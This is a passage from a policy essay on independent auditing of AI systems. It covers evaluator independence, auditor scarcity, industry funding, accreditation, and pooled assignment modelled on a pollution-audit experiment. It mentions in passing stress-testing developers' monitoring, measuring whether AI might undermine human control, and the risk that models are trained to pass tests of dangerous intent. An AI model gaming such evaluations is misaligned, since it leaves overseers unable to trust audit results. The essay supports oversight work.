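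This rule gives the company considerable control over evidence from interviews, the source Chiodo values most. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that a manager ignored a warning, and no document records it. OpenAI could decline to confirm the conversation, and the public would learn only that the company had refused to attest to something. But the rule also protects readers from being misled by an employee who is mistaken or has a grudge.

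The label "independent evaluator" covers very different relationships. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work seems closer to contracting than to auditing. Anthropic has engaged the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Accenture helps companies and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial reason to want its customers to trust the models, and a rule against owning shares doesn't cover that interest.

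### How many auditors are there?

METR's website lists 25 technical staff. A team of six at one company is about a quarter of that staff, and teams of the same size at all six signatories of the accord would require 36 people. METR has also agreed to examine OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and intends to stress-test the company's monitoring again. Other evaluators exist, but the same few appear repeatedly in these agreements.

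Apollo will put six people into OpenAI for four months, or two person-years for two reports. Reading enough of the hiring assistant's exchanges to show a violation rate below 1 in 100,000 would take one person 14 years. The assessors at OpenAI won't do that kind of reading, but the figures show how quickly an ambitious audit could occupy everyone qualified to do it.

Audits need people with a wide mix of skills. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team has to mirror the development team role for role, or nobody can audit the roles it lacks. Desai says that people who understand model behaviour and attacks often lack experience checking controls and evidence, and that the reverse is true of assurance professionals. Chiodo's rule is probably too strict for a narrow audit, since one that only calculates an impact ratio doesn't need an expert in data-centre hardware.

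Developers and auditors want to hire many of the same people. Gyges notes that METR's staff earn non-profit salaries, and they could presumably earn much more at the companies they examine. Developers can also try to buy whole auditing organisations. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If Goodfire had accepted, one of the four outside assessors would have become part of the company it assesses.

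Most of the new money for auditing comes from the industry. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion on capacity for this work over five years, or about $400 million a year together. In METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the nonprofit was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. The gap is partly because the first figure covers a whole new business and the second a single programme. But a field that grows mainly on developers' money will tend to produce auditors whose clients are developers. Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

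More auditors won't help much if they don't know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science. Companies rarely make standardised claims that someone could check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, and her argument goes against METR's apparent interest in more auditing work. The argument applies less to the hiring assistant, because auditors know how to calculate an impact ratio, and the problems with New York's audits more often came from poor data or a lax rule.

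### Who should choose the auditor and pay the bill?

The cheapest remedy is a register like California's, which gives applicants and regulators a list of auditors. If the state can remove auditors from the register, they risk losing their registration as well as their clients. But a register that admits anyone who fills in the form would not screen out a firm like Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

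Accreditation adds a check by another body on an auditor's competence and impartiality. Desai wants auditors to be accredited where appropriate, to disclose commercial relationships before work starts, and to have their quality independently reviewed. She points to a new joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, and repeats the tests every quarter. Accreditation risks favouring large established firms, including Desai's, over small groups that may know more about the models. She does acknowledge a similar danger for small developers, who might be unable to afford an expensive process.

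The British government prefers to build up the profession first. In its September 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, it plans a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could lead to professional certification or registration. It also offers £11 million for new assurance methods. This approach seems sensible while methods are changing so fast, but it does nothing to stop a vendor from choosing the most lenient certified professional.

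A standards board could write common criteria and inspect auditors' work, as the American board has done for company accounts since Enron. If Cotra is right, a board that tried to define a test for dangerous intentions today would probably produce a bad one, and companies would then train their models to pass it. But rules about the auditor's relationship with the client don't depend on better science, so a board could already require auditors to disclose every fee from the client, list what the client kept out of scope, and register each audit before it starts. Registration would expose a vendor that hired five auditors and published only one report.

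The remaining idea is to have companies pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, so that clients neither choose nor directly pay them. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington, has proposed a clearinghouse for pooled funding. Pollution control provides unusually good evidence for this approach. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely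 to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pool and how much from the repeat measurements. AI audits would need some version of both. An impact ratio is easy to recalculate. For criteria that require judgement, the fund could occasionally give an auditor a copy of the system with a deliberately planted flaw, as in an auditing game, and see whether the auditor finds it.

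Pooling works less well for frontier models, because random assignment requires several qualified candidates. If METR and a handful of others are the only realistic choices, a draw will often select an organisation that already works with the company and hopes to do so again. A law could at least stop the company from dismissing the evaluators it draws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) now proposes legislation that covers both auditing and embedded evaluators. This could answer part of Gyges's objection if the evaluators' access no longer depended on an invitation.

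The prospects are better for hiring tools because the statistics are simpler and more firms can do them. If fifty employers rent the same assistant, they could split the cost of one thorough audit equally and have it done by a firm that none of them chose. The auditor could also ask for all fifty employers' records, which would let it identify an applicant whom the assistant had ranked too low at every one of them.
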